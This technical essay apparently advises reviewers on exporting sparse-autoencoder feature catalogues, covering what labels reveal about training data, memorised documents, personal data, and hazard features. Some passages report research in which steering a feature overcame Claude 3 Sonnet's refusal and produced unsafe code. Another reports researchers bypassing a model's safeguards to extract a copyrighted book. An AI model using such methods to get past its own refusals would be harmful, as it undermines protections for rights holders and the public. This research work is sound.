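A concept ten times as common as the threshold then has a 91% chance of having a feature, and a concept ten times rarer than the threshold has a 9% chance. But under Zipf's law, there are about a hundred times as many concepts around the lower frequency, since it is a hundred times lower. If there are 1,000 concepts around the higher frequency, there are about 100,000 around the lower one. About 910 of the common concepts and 9,100 of the rare ones would have features, so most labels from these two groups would belong to the rare concepts. The real curve may be steeper, which would make a label better evidence that a concept was common in training, but an outsider can't assume that every concept with a feature was.

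Groups of concepts are more informative than single concepts. An outsider could take 200 dental terms, count how often each occurs in public web text, and find the frequency at which half of them have features. Suppose this halfway point is one mention in 12 million tokens for ordinary words but one in 36 million for dental terms. Dental terms would then get features at a third of the usual frequency, which suggests that they were about three times as common in the text used to build the dictionary as on the public web.

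Templeton and colleagues didn't try this. The method assumes that the threshold is the same for all subjects, and they tested only four categories of everyday words. Technical terms often have several words and variant spellings, so the threshold could differ for them. A threefold difference might also come from how the outsider counted, but a tenfold difference across a large enough group of terms would be hard to dismiss.

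Two dictionaries of different sizes also give more information than one. If a concept has a feature in the largest Sonnet dictionary but not in the middle one, the best guess is that its frequency lies between the two thresholds, which are 830,000 and 3.7 million mentions in the invented corpus. A reviewer who has already approved one catalogue should consider this when a team asks to export a larger one.

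Counting the labels on each subject doesn't show how much of the training data concerned that subject. If 8% of the labels concern medicine, it doesn't follow that 8% of the training data did, for two reasons.

1. The number of features on a subject depends on the size of the dictionary. Sonnet's smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. The model and its training data were the same in all three cases.

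2. Varied subjects get more features than repetitive ones. Suppose two subjects each take up 1% of the text. The first consists of 100 concepts that each occur once in 10,000 tokens, and the second consists of 10,000 concepts that each occur once in a million. All of these are well above the largest dictionary's threshold, so the second subject would get roughly a hundred times as many features as the first.

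Activity counts avoid both problems because they measure how much text activates each feature rather than how many features there are. If the counts come from text like the training data, they are the most sensitive column for anyone worried about revealing the mix.

Even a perfect set of labels would leave some facts about the data unknown. The threshold concerns frequencies, so it doesn't indicate the total size of the corpus. A concept that is common because one spam page was copied a million times looks the same as one that a million people wrote about. Labels don't show whether the owner bought, licensed or scraped the text. They also reveal little about the mix of languages, because many of Sonnet's features respond to the same concept in several languages.

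### The SAE's text or the model's text

All of this assumes that the features reflect the model's training data. They may instead reflect the text that researchers used to train the SAE.

Concepts that were common in the text used for the Sonnet study's SAEs were usually common in Sonnet's training data too, so the study can't show which of the two frequencies matters more. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know.

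The LessWrong post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* illustrates the problem with a thought experiment. Researchers train a model on The Pile with Wikipedia removed, then train an SAE on the model's internal activity while it reads text that includes Wikipedia. The post predicts that the SAE would learn features for Wikipedia's citation format or neutral style, though neither was in the model's training data.

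This is plausible because the model already represents brackets, dates, surnames and web links, and an SAE tends to give a combination of these its own feature if the combination recurs in the SAE's training text. An outsider who saw the label "Wikipedia citations" would naturally but wrongly conclude that the model had trained on Wikipedia. Some features looked meaningful even in the SAEs trained on random networks, which had learned nothing.

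The post raises this as a worry, without confidence that it happens in practice. It also argues that using the model's own training text probably would not fully solve the problem, since a concept can be common in that text without being one the model uses. A way to recognize features from the model's weights would help. The post suggests testing whether anyone can tell five real SAE features from five made-up ones with similar properties without consulting the dataset.

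Specialised dictionaries illustrate the confound. Researchers who study rare concepts sometimes train an SAE on text from a single subject. A virology term might occur once in a billion tokens of general text. By the threshold rule, a general dictionary would need about a billion live features to be likely to include it. If a team instead trains the SAE on virology papers in which the term occurs once in 100,000 tokens, about 100,000 live features would be enough, assuming the term's frequency in the SAE's training text is what matters. The resulting catalogue would be full of virology only because the team chose virology papers.

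The example request from the enclave team could raise the same problem. If the team trained its SAE on a public collection, much of what looks like the owner's recipe may be that collection's. The owner can check, because it has both sets of text:

1. Choose 100 concepts that are ten times as common as the threshold in the SAE's text but ten times rarer than the threshold in the model's training data. Choose another 100 for which the reverse is true.

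2. Look for features for all 200, using the method from the Sonnet study.

3. Compare the two groups. On the invented curve above, if only the SAE's text matters, about 91 concepts in the first group will have features and about 9 in the second. If only the model's training data matters, the numbers will be the other way round.

The real result will probably fall between the two patterns. The closer it is to the first, the less the labels reveal about the owner's training data. The owner should keep the list of test concepts secret, because the list itself shows what that data contains.

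### Studies that read a text collection through features

Some researchers want to use features to learn what text a model was trained on. In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) trained a small language model on about 7.6 million tokens from 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen, George Eliot and the Brontë sisters. They then trained an SAE on each of the model's eight layers and looked for themes in the features.

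They wrote 665 short prompts and tagged each with one or more of eleven concepts, including marriage, wealth, love and duty. "His wife", for example, counts as marriage, male and female. They kept only features that were clearly active on 5 to 150 prompts, and matched each to the concept it detected best. If a feature also detected a second concept fairly well, they counted this as a link between the two concepts.

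Gender, family and marriage formed a stable core across the layers. In the last layer, marriage was strongly linked to society and wealth but only weakly to love. Mahran and Simbeck note that this agrees with literary scholarship, which describes marriage in the period as largely an economic arrangement.

This result is encouraging, but it's a weak test of whether someone who didn't know the training data could work out what it contained. Mahran and Simbeck chose the eleven concepts because they already knew the novels, and they acknowledge that other concepts might have produced different results. Only one feature had scandal as its main concept, although the novels do contain scandal. They say scandal was hard to capture in short prompts, so its rarity among the features may reflect the prompts rather than the novels. They also trained the SAEs on the same novels as the model, so the study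 can't show whether a feature comes from the model's training data or the SAEs'. A stronger test would train the SAEs on other books and ask people who had never seen the list of novels to guess what was on it.

Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, tested whether an old dictionary still fits a model after further training on different text. They repeatedly trained two open models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, each time on text written by the model's previous version. After five rounds, they compared each model with a control that had received the same amount of training on real text.

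As models were trained on their own output, the original SAEs reconstructed their internal activity less and less accurately compared with the controls. In Gemma, this gap was small in an early layer and large in a late one. Training the SAEs further removed most of the gap, which suggests that the main problem was an outdated dictionary.

A simplified example, loosely based on their mathematical analysis, shows how they separate the two possibilities. Suppose a model's state has two entries with variances of 4 and 1, and a dictionary can keep only one of them. It keeps the first, which leaves an average squared error of 1. If later training changes the variances to 2 and 3, the old dictionary's error rises to 3. An updated dictionary would keep the second entry and have an error of 2, so updating removes only the 1 unit of error that comes from using an old dictionary.

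A competitor could take a bad fit as a hint that the owner had changed its training data between two versions of a model, but the fit would not show what the owner had added. Gupte and colleagues could attribute the change to synthetic text only because they had trained the controls themselves. A competitor would also need the new model's internal activity, which a catalogue doesn't contain.

### What tokenizers and token vectors already reveal

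A catalogue may not be the best way to learn about a company's training data. Many companies publish their tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so that customers can estimate the cost of a request. Hayase and colleagues showed that a tokenizer can reveal the mix of text used to build it.

Most tokenizers are built with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes, roughly one per letter, and repeatedly joins the most common neighbouring pair into a new token. The finished tokenizer keeps the order of these merges. In GPT-4o's tokenizer, the 52nd merge joins a semicolon to a line break, which suggests that the tokenizer's training data contained a lot of computer code.

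Each merge puts a limit on the possible mixes. Suppose that in every 1,000 pairs, English text has 30 cases of "t" followed by "h" and none of a semicolon followed by a line break. Code has 5 and 20. If the procedure merged the semicolon pair first, that pair must have been at least as common in the whole mixture. Writing α for the share of code, this means

$$20\alpha \geq 30(1 - \alpha) + 5\alpha$$

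so code made up at least two thirds of the text. If "th" came first, code made up at most two thirds. A real tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges. Hayase and colleagues combine the limits from many of them and look for the mix that violates them least, since their sample texts never match the original data exactly.

The researchers tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures of data. With five languages, the estimate of a language's share was typically off by about 0.02 percentage points. The error was larger, a little over 1 point, with five kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, because these share most of their vocabulary. No one has shown that feature labels can approach this accuracy.

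The method gave estimates of 63% code for GPT-3.5's tokenizer and 39% non-English text for GPT-4o's. For the tokenizer that the first two generations of Claude shared, it gave 57.5% code, 38.8% English and 3.7% other languages. Anthropic used a different, closed tokenizer for Claude 3, so a catalogue for Sonnet could be more valuable to a competitor than one for a model with a public tokenizer.

Estimates based on a tokenizer have a confound much like the one from the SAE's text. Meta reported that 82% of the training data for its first Llama model came from two large web collections and 4.5% from books. Hayase and colleagues used the model's tokenizer to estimate the mix, and got 11.3% web text and 23.1% books. They suspect that Meta built the tokenizer from a different mix of text than it used to train the model. If so, their estimate could be badly wrong about the model's training data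 even if it correctly describes the tokenizer's.

Such mismatches can leave traces in the model itself. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) searched for "glitch tokens", which are in a tokenizer's vocabulary but rarely or never appear in the model's training data. These tokens, of which "SolidGoldMagikarp" is the best known, can make a model behave strangely.

A model's weights can help show which tokens it met in training. Every token has its own vector, which the model looks up whenever it reads that token. Weight decay, a common training method, steadily shrinks the numbers in these vectors unless learning from the training text keeps them large. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, a 2025 analysis, found about 936 tokens with very short vectors in gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI had published. These tokens probably never occurred in its training.

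The analysis also found Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites among the tokens with unusually long vectors. GPT-5 uses the same tokenizer, so the analyst asked it to translate these phrases. It translated some consistently and failed on others, which suggests that its training data contained the ones it could translate. Those phrases also tended to have more search results on GitHub, a site for sharing code, though they may be more common everywhere online.

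This evidence avoids the SAE confound because it comes from the model rather than from a separately chosen text. It requires the token vectors, which a normal catalogue doesn't include. A reviewer should refuse them if a team adds them to its request.

### What developers must already publish

Some facts about training data are public by law, so a catalogue that only confirms them reveals little. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's template from July 2025, providers name large public datasets and the web domains they scraped most heavily, but give the amount of text only in broad bands.

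California's law AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 to generative AI systems, including free ones, released to Californians since the start of 2022. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets covering twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the data, the types and approximate number of data points, and the dates of collection. Developers must also disclose whether they bought or licensed the data, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and whether they used synthetic data.

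The summaries can be very general. OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems under broad headings such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works, and Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* notes that developers don't have to publish the full contents of their datasets.

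Elon Musk's company xAI is trying to block the law. It argues that California is forcing it to speak, that the law is too vague, and that making it reveal trade secrets would take its property without compensation. It also claims that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect.

On 4 March 2026 federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces passages in which he reasoned that the summaries help the public choose between competing models. According to Mondaq, he accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had relied on generalities and had not shown how its datasets differ from its competitors'.

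xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. The judges appeared sceptical of xAI's position, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, though one of them asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so a ruling either way would leave the constitutional questions open.

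Neither law requires developers to publish the proportions of their mix in any detail, or how often particular concepts occur. A catalogue made from internal training text could therefore reveal details that the owner has no duty to disclose. To judge how much it adds, the reviewer should compare it with the owner's published summaries and with what can be inferred from the tokenizer, if it is public. A few thousand labels about Python would reveal little if the tokenizer already suggests a large share of code. Evidence that the owner had used ten times as much dental text as the public web contains would be new, and a competitor could act on it.

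## Checking for memorised documents and personal data

A single letter or medical record barely affects the proportions of a training mix, but exposing it could do real harm. A catalogue's example texts could quote the document, or a label could name it or a person it mentions. Someone could also run the document through the model and check whether the features' activity suggests that the model was trained on it. That test needs the model and the SAE, which an ordinary catalogue doesn't include.

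### Text copied into the examples

The enclave team in the example request wants to take out 20 snippets for each of 12 million live features. If each snippet is 40 tokens long, the file contains

$$12{,}000{,}000 \times 20 \times 40 = 9.6 \text{ billion tokens}$$

That is about 7 billion English words, or 70,000 books of 100,000 words each. Many passages will appear more than once, because the same passage can be a strong example for several features. But even if only a tenth of the text is unique, that leaves the equivalent of 7,000 books.

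In a training corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 9.6 billion is only about 0.1%, but the snippets aren't a random sample. Every feature gets 20 of them, however rare its subject, so documents on rare subjects are more likely to be exposed. Suppose the text contains 50 million passages about football and 30 about a rare disease, and each subject has a feature. The file would then show 20 passages on each subject. If the disease passages came from patient records, 20 of the 30 would leave the enclave.

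A 40-token snippet is 4% of a 1,000-token document, so an outsider would need at least 25 snippets to rebuild all of it. They could get that many if the document is the main source on several narrow subjects, since the features for each subject would draw on it. A single snippet could still expose personal data, because a name and a diagnosis easily fit in one.

Some features inherently pick out personal details. Templeton and colleagues mention two Sonnet features that respond to San Francisco's places and phone numbers, and the strongest examples for such features may well include phone numbers. The examples published for Sonnet contain some contact details from public web text. Elsewhere, the researchers protected privacy by removing a real person's name from an error message that Sonnet had made up.

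The Sonnet examples came from public collections, so they reveal little that wasn't already available, although a searchable catalogue can make that information easier to find. Examples from internal training text could expose details that had never been public. They would also show whether the owner had used a document, without membership inference, the usual test of whether a text was in a model's training data.

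### Labels that name a person or a work

Sonnet's dictionaries have features for Margaret Thatcher, Abraham Lincoln, Amelia Earhart, Albert Einstein and Rosalind Franklin, all of whom a language model would be expected to know about. The largest dictionary also has a feature for the computer game Universal Paperclips. Its label shows that the dictionary separates out references to the game, but not that Sonnet can reproduce any of the game's text. Similarly, a feature for a novel may respond to reviews and fan discussions rather than to the novel's text.

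A label about personal data may describe only a category, without identifying anybody. For example, Neuronpedia, a website for browsing feature dictionaries, lists a feature in Google's small open model Gemma-2B with the label "references to privacy and personal data".

A private person is unlikely to have their own feature, because the frequency threshold implies this would take roughly 830,000 mentions in the 10-trillion-token corpus. But a label can still name a private person by accident. For example, if a feature responds to email signatures and 12 of its 20 snippets come from the same employee, the labeller may well put that employee's name in the label. The reviewer should therefore search the labels for names.

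### Whether a document can have its own feature

The threshold for the largest Sonnet dictionary is about one occurrence in 12 million tokens. Suppose that a 1,000-token document appears 100 times in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens. If each copy counts as one mention, the document occurs once in 100 billion tokens, which makes it about 8,000 times too rare:

$$\frac{10^{11}}{1.2 \times 10^{7}} \approx 8{,}300$$

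If every token of every copy counts, the document accounts for 100,000 tokens, or one in 100 million. It is then only about 8 times too rare:

$$\frac{10^{8}}{1.2 \times 10^{7}} \approx 8.3$$

The results differ by a factor of 1,000, which is the document's length in tokens. The better count depends on when a feature for the document would be active. A feature that responds only to the title would be active about once per copy. One that stays active throughout the document could help the SAE reconstruct the model's state at 1,000 tokens per copy, so training would be more likely to produce it.

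The table gives the number of copies each kind of text would need to reach the threshold.

| Text | Length in tokens | Copies needed, counting mentions | Copies needed, counting tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 200 | 830,000 | 4,200 |
| Report | 1,000 | 830,000 | 830 |
| Novel | 130,000 | 830,000 | 7 |

The figure of seven copies for a novel is hard to believe, because a single feature would have to be useful across 130,000 tokens about different people, places and events. A feature dedicated to one document adds less than the token count suggests, because the document's tokens already activate features for its words, subject and style.

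Templeton and colleagues measured the mention-count threshold only for single words, and nobody has shown that it applies to whole documents. If the SAE's training text matters more than the model's, a document missing from the SAE's text may get no feature, however often it appeared in the model's training text.

The texts most likely to pass on either count are short and extremely common, such as software licences, cookie notices, the disclaimers under business emails and well-known prayers. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) offers some support for this, reporting that SAEs rebuild the model's state more accurately, and with fewer active features, on short token sequences that are more common. A confidential text could pass if its owner repeated it on purpose, for instance if a company put the same page of secret instructions at the start of a million training conversations.

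A model can memorise a document without having a feature for it. Because it produces text one token at a time, it can recite a passage without a single direction that stands for the whole passage. Repetition also affects memorisation. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment on a 160-million-parameter model in which only part of the network could learn. This restricted model didn't memorise a sequence that appeared once in 50,000 training examples. At a frequency of once in 10,000, a version with frozen attention heads memorised 40 tokens on average, about 80% as many as a model that could adjust all its weights.

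### Evidence in the part that the dictionary misses

*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation*, from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, tests whether a dictionary preserves the evidence that a document was in a model's fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of texts. The researchers split each of the model's internal states into two parts:

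$$\mathbf{x} = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \mathbf{r}$$

Here **x̂** is the SAE's reconstruction, and the residual **r** is what the SAE fails to reconstruct. One detector was trained on the reconstructions and another on the residuals, to distinguish documents used in fine-tuning from those that weren't.

In controlled experiments on the open Pythia models, detection was weaker when the detector had only the reconstruction. Detectors that used the residual recovered much of the lost signal. The residual also did better than the reconstruction in all ten combinations of model and SAE, which covered six families of model architecture. The researchers found that document length, word choice and the size of the activity vectors couldn't explain the pattern. A test with shuffled labels didn't account for it either.

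A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose an SAE's dictionary has only the vector (1, 0). A document from the fine-tuning set puts the model in the state (3, 0.2), and a similar new document puts it in the state (3, −0.2). The SAE reconstructs both as (3, 0), so the reconstructions contain no evidence of membership. The residuals are (0, 0.2) and (0, −0.2), which a detector can separate perfectly. In the real experiments, the reconstruction kept some evidence, but the residual kept more. A likely reason is that an SAE has a limited number of features and uses them for patterns that recur across many texts, while a single document leaves a small trace specific to that document.

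This is reassuring for an owner worried about a catalogue, because the catalogue contains neither the residual nor the features' activity on a new document. But it also means that an owner who finds nothing suspicious in a model's dictionary can't conclude that the model has memorised no documents. A team that asks to export raw activity or reconstruction errors so that others can check its work is asking for the material in which this study found the strongest membership evidence.

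*Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (Slack and Al Moubayed, 2025) examines memorisation during fine-tuning in models ranging from 1.4 billion to 70 billion parameters. Memorisation rose dramatically in the first few passes through the data.

It can be hard to detect whether a text was in the training data, even with full access to the model's activity. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, trained simple classifiers on the residual stream of two open models. They measured how often a classifier scored a random training text higher than a random text from outside the training set, so guessing would give 0.5. The best result was 0.78, for Qwen2-7B, but a date cutoff separated the two groups of texts in that test. The classifier did much better than a baseline that used only the words and surface statistics,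 though it may still have picked up other differences between older and newer writing.

For the Tulu3 model, Dai and colleagues compared texts from its post-training data with held-out texts from the same two collections. The best scores were 0.553 and 0.605. A score of 0.605 means that, given one training text and one held-out text, the classifier ranks the pair correctly about 605 times in 1,000. That is far too weak to prove that the owner used a particular document.

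Paraphrasing makes membership tests less reliable. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) uses SAEs to guide rewrites of training texts that change the wording and structure but keep the meaning. Leading tests performed worse on models fine-tuned on these rewrites, and the paper concludes that such tests are not enough on their own for a copyright audit.

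### What features reveal about personal data

Most work on SAEs and personal data tries to stop a model from revealing what it has memorised. In *PrivacyScalpel*, Frikha, Ar Razi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two open models on emails from the energy company Enron. They took 3,300 pairs of names and email addresses and put each name into four prompts designed to get the matching address. The fine-tuned Gemma2-2b gave the right address in 5.15% of the 13,200 attempts, or about 680.

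They then trained an SAE with 65,536 features on about a billion tokens of general text. To find features related to email addresses, they ran 1,538 Enron passages through the model and ranked the features by how strongly they activated from the address onwards. Switching off the top features while the model wrote its answer reduced the number of addresses it revealed. The table compares this with switching off the same number of entries in the model's activations without an SAE. "Test score" is the average result on three question-answering tests.

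| Number switched off | Leaks with SAE | Test score with SAE | Leaks without SAE | Test score without SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.15% | 58.5% | 5.15% | 58.8% |
| 100 | 3.72% | 58.5% | 4.58% | 58.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.03% | 58.3% | 2.83% | 58.1% |
| 2,000 | 0.01% | 58.1% | 0.01% | 55.4% |

Switching off 100 features left most of the leaks, but switching off 1,000 stopped nearly all of them. This suggests that the model relies on many features to write the addresses. The method doesn't look for a separate feature for each person, and many of the features it finds may concern email addresses in general, in which case their labels wouldn't show whose addresses the model knows. The question-answering tests cover science and everyday reasoning, so they wouldn't show whether the model could still write a harmless email address.

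Some of the correct answers may also have been guesses. A model that has never seen Jane Smith's address might still guess that it is her first and last name followed by "@gmail.com". In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026), two multilingual models produced the right email address for only about 0.1% of English prompts. Around 90% of the correct answers were Gmail addresses, and on average the addresses overlapped heavily with cues in the prompt. The Enron prompts contained names too, so a 5.15% success rate doesn't mean the model had memorised 5.15% of the addresses.

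Signs of memorisation vary with the kind of personal data. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) tests three open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, using 50 pairs of texts for each model and type of data. On a logarithmic scale where 0 means no sign of memorisation, email addresses scored above 2.4 in every model. Phone numbers and patient IDs showed largely no sign, and the results for names varied between models. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a result for email addresses holds for other kinds of personal data.

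Switching off features may also leave the underlying information in the model. *PATCH* (2026) finds that the internal pathways through which models leak personal data persist after existing defences are applied. Its method edits those pathways and reduces leakage by up to 65% on one measure.

### Getting books and lyrics out by prompting

An outsider may not need a catalogue to check whether a model has memorised a famous text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the open models it studied hadn't memorised most books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel and *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

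Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) then tested four commercial models in *Extracting books from production language models*. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards. They recovered 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3 without needing to bypass safeguards, while GPT-4.1 stopped after about 4%. Companies have since replaced all four models, so these figures don't describe current models.

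To assemble a 100,000-token novel from a catalogue, an outsider would need at least 2,500 snippets of 40 tokens that together cover the whole book. Prompting works best for extracting texts that appeared many times in the model's training data, but snippets can expose a text that occurs only once, even if the model could never reproduce it. The reviewer should therefore worry less about bestsellers than about obscure documents in the text that supplied the snippets.

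GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known German authors. It argued that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that the chatbot reproduced large parts of them word for word in response to simple questions, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The Munich court largely agreed with GEMA on 11 November 2025.

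The court found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in reproducible form, and that such memorisation is itself a reproduction under copyright law. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. The ruling therefore covers the copy inside the model as well as the chatbot's answers.

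German law allows some copying for text and data mining, but the court held that this exception didn't apply (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*). The court accepted that developers can't easily remove data from a trained model, but still made them responsible for preventing further infringements (Bird & Bird, *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*). GEMA lost one claim, which was that altered lyrics had been falsely attributed to the original writers.

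The ruling covers only the nine lyrics and isn't final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and the case summary lists the appeal as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Munich court also mentioned a Hungarian case, C-250/25, in which the EU's Court of Justice was due to clarify some of the same questions.

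If the ruling stands, evidence that a model contains a particular text could matter in court even if nobody has prompted the chatbot to produce it. A label that names a song would be weak evidence, because the feature may respond only to discussion of the song. But a rights holder could use the label to choose which lyrics to try as prompts. Snippets that quote protected lyrics would also be a problem, because the exported file would itself contain a copy.

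### Checks before release

The team can confirm where the examples came from by comparing every snippet, inside the enclave, with the owner's internal text and the public collection it claims to have used. A snippet found only in the internal text should not leave the enclave. The team should drop any snippet it can't trace, or replace it with public text.

The team should then remove duplicates, join overlapping snippets and rank the source documents by how much of each appears in the file. A list of the 1,000 most exposed documents is short enough for people to read. Limiting the file to, say, two snippets per document would prevent anyone from rebuilding a long document, but it wouldn't protect a short record.

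Automatic filters can search the snippets and labels for personal details. The interpretability company Goodfire describes a system for the Japanese company Rakuten that uses a model's internal activity to detect personal data in text. To avoid using real customers' details, Goodfire had to train its detectors on synthetic examples and then make them work on real text. A filter that does well on invented addresses may miss the untidy ones people write, so the reviewer should also have someone read a random sample of the snippets the filter passed.

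Planted test strings help to measure what a filter misses. The reviewer could hide 300 made-up names, addresses and phone numbers in a copy of the file, written in varied and untidy formats. If the filter finds all 300, its miss rate on details like these is probably below 1%, since a filter that missed 1% would find all of them only about 5% of the time:

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

A miss rate of 1% may still be too high. If one in 1,000 of the 240 million snippets contains personal details, there are 240,000 such snippets, and 2,400 of them would remain in the export.

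Planting fake records in the model's training data shows how much repetition it takes before a text reaches the catalogue. Before training, the owner can create unique records and insert some of them once and others 10, 100 or 10,000 times. After the team has built the catalogue, the reviewer searches its snippets and labels for each record. If even the records planted once turn up in the snippets, the team has probably drawn its examples from the training data.

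The owner can also test whether the model has memorised the planted records. For each one, the owner creates 999 similar records that were never in the training data and ranks all 1,000 by the probability the model assigns to them. If the model has learned nothing about the planted record, that record has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. One first place among 20 planted records could be luck, but several would be strong evidence of memorisation.

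If the owner planted no records before training, the team can fine-tune a copy of the model on some instead. The test would then measure memorisation from fine-tuning, which may be stronger than memorisation of text that appeared once in the original training data. Random strings differ from ordinary prose, so the owner should plant some realistic letters and reports as well.

The team can give the model the opening of each real document that the owner considers especially sensitive, inside the enclave, and measure how much of the rest it reproduces. As a comparison, the team should run the same test on similar documents written after the model's training ended, because a model can often complete standard phrases without having memorised the document. The owner should keep the list of sensitive documents and the results in the enclave.

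## Judging what hazard labels show about dangerous capabilities

Suppose a search of the enclave team's catalogue finds a feature labelled "production of biological weapons", and the label passes every accuracy test. A newspaper that obtained the file might report that the model can help people build such weapons. The label alone doesn't show that. It could be evidence for any of four claims, which run from weak to strong:

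1. The model met the topic in its training text.
2. The model represents the topic, so its internal activity changes in a consistent way when the topic comes up.
3. The model can answer questions on the topic.
4. The model can help someone carry out the harmful activity.

Similarly, a customs officer may recognize an explosives manual without being able to pass an exam on it, and a student who passes the exam may be unable to do the laboratory work.

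The first claim can be established without labels. It is true of nearly every large language model, because the web is full of news, history and fiction about weapons and crime. The other three are harder to judge, and the evidence for them comes from quite different experiments.

### The dangerous-content features of Claude 3 Sonnet

The largest Sonnet dictionary has a feature related to producing biological weapons. The examples Templeton and colleagues print for it discuss in general terms why such weapons are a threat and hard to detect. These examples read like magazine articles, so they don't show whether Sonnet knows anything more technical.

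In their section on dangerous content, the researchers describe a steering test for the scam-email feature but not for this feature. Under steering, Sonnet wrote an email that asked for a million dollars and told a vague story about dire circumstances. Sonnet could presumably have written such a commonplace letter without help. The steering overcame a refusal, but that isn't evidence that the feature holds a skill.

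In another test, the researchers held a feature for unsafe code at five times the highest activity they had recorded in ordinary text. Sonnet then wrote a short program with a memory error that it normally avoids. This shows that the feature can influence harmful output, but only when its activity is well above that recorded maximum.

A hazard feature may help a model to refuse, though a reader who saw only its label could easily take it for a sign of danger. When someone asked Sonnet how to make an illegal drug, its answer began "I cannot". The researchers estimated how much each feature contributed to the word "cannot", and the largest contribution came from a general feature for harmful content, which is active on descriptions of drugs, card theft, violence and abuse.

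Templeton and colleagues warn that people shouldn't change their view of how dangerous models are just because such features exist. They expect any model trained on varied text to develop them, and they distinguish between knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying. Anthropic has an interest in saying this about its own product, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting the company.

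They think it is more useful to ask when the features are active. For instance, they want to know which features must be active, and which inactive, before Claude gives advice on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A catalogue can't show this, because it doesn't record the model's activity during such a conversation.

A feature can be very active on a question but contribute little to the answer, so its activity may be weak evidence of how the model finds that answer. In one experiment, the researchers gave Sonnet a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They switched off features one at a time to measure each one's effect on the answer, Sacramento. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effect. The feature for Bryant's team, the Los Angeles Lakers, had one of the five largest effects but ranked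 only 70th in activity. The researchers call this example somewhat cherry-picked.

### Suppressing features to remove hazardous biology

If hazard features hold the knowledge a model uses to answer dangerous questions, suppressing them should make the model fail on those questions without changing its other answers. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tested this on two small open models from Google, Gemma 2B and the newer Gemma 2 2B.

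They took their questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test that stands in for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its biology part has 1,273 questions with four options each. Gemma 2B answered 560 of them correctly, or 44%, but pure guessing would give about 25%. If the model knew a share *k* of the answers and guessed the rest, then

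$$k + \frac{1-k}{4} = 0.44, \quad \text{so} \quad k \approx 0.25$$

Farrell and colleagues used a stricter standard. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options, which left 172, or 13.5%.

Even these 172 questions didn't all require knowledge of biology. When the researchers deleted the question and showed only the options, the model still chose the right one in every order for 39 of them. The test has some giveaways: the longest option is correct in 42% of questions, and "All of the above" is usually right when it appears. The model seems to have needed the question for the other 133, about 10% of the total, so a score of 44% may reflect firm knowledge of only about that share of the material.

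The researchers used two methods to choose which features to suppress, neither of which relied on labels. In one, they ran the SAE on bioweapons-related text and on Wikipedia articles. They discarded features that were active on more than about 1% of the Wikipedia text, then chose the remaining features that were active most often on the hazardous text.

In the other, they estimated how much each feature contributed to a correct answer:

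$$a_i = f_i(\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{g})$$

Here **g** is the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's state would most favour the correct option over the wrong ones. A feature scores highly if it is strongly active and its vector points in that direction. For each question, the researchers suppressed the 20 highest-scoring features to see whether the answer changed, and dropped any feature whose suppression spoiled too many answers on other subjects. This method caused slightly fewer side effects on Gemma 2B, though the researchers did not settle which method is best.

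One closely studied feature responds to text about evolution, mutation and natural selection, and it was active on a question about antibiotic resistance in animals. Setting its activity to zero made no noticeable difference, and the model still gave the correct option a probability above 99%. The answer changed only with the activity forced well below zero, which never happens naturally. At about −20, the model gave one wrong option a probability above 99%.

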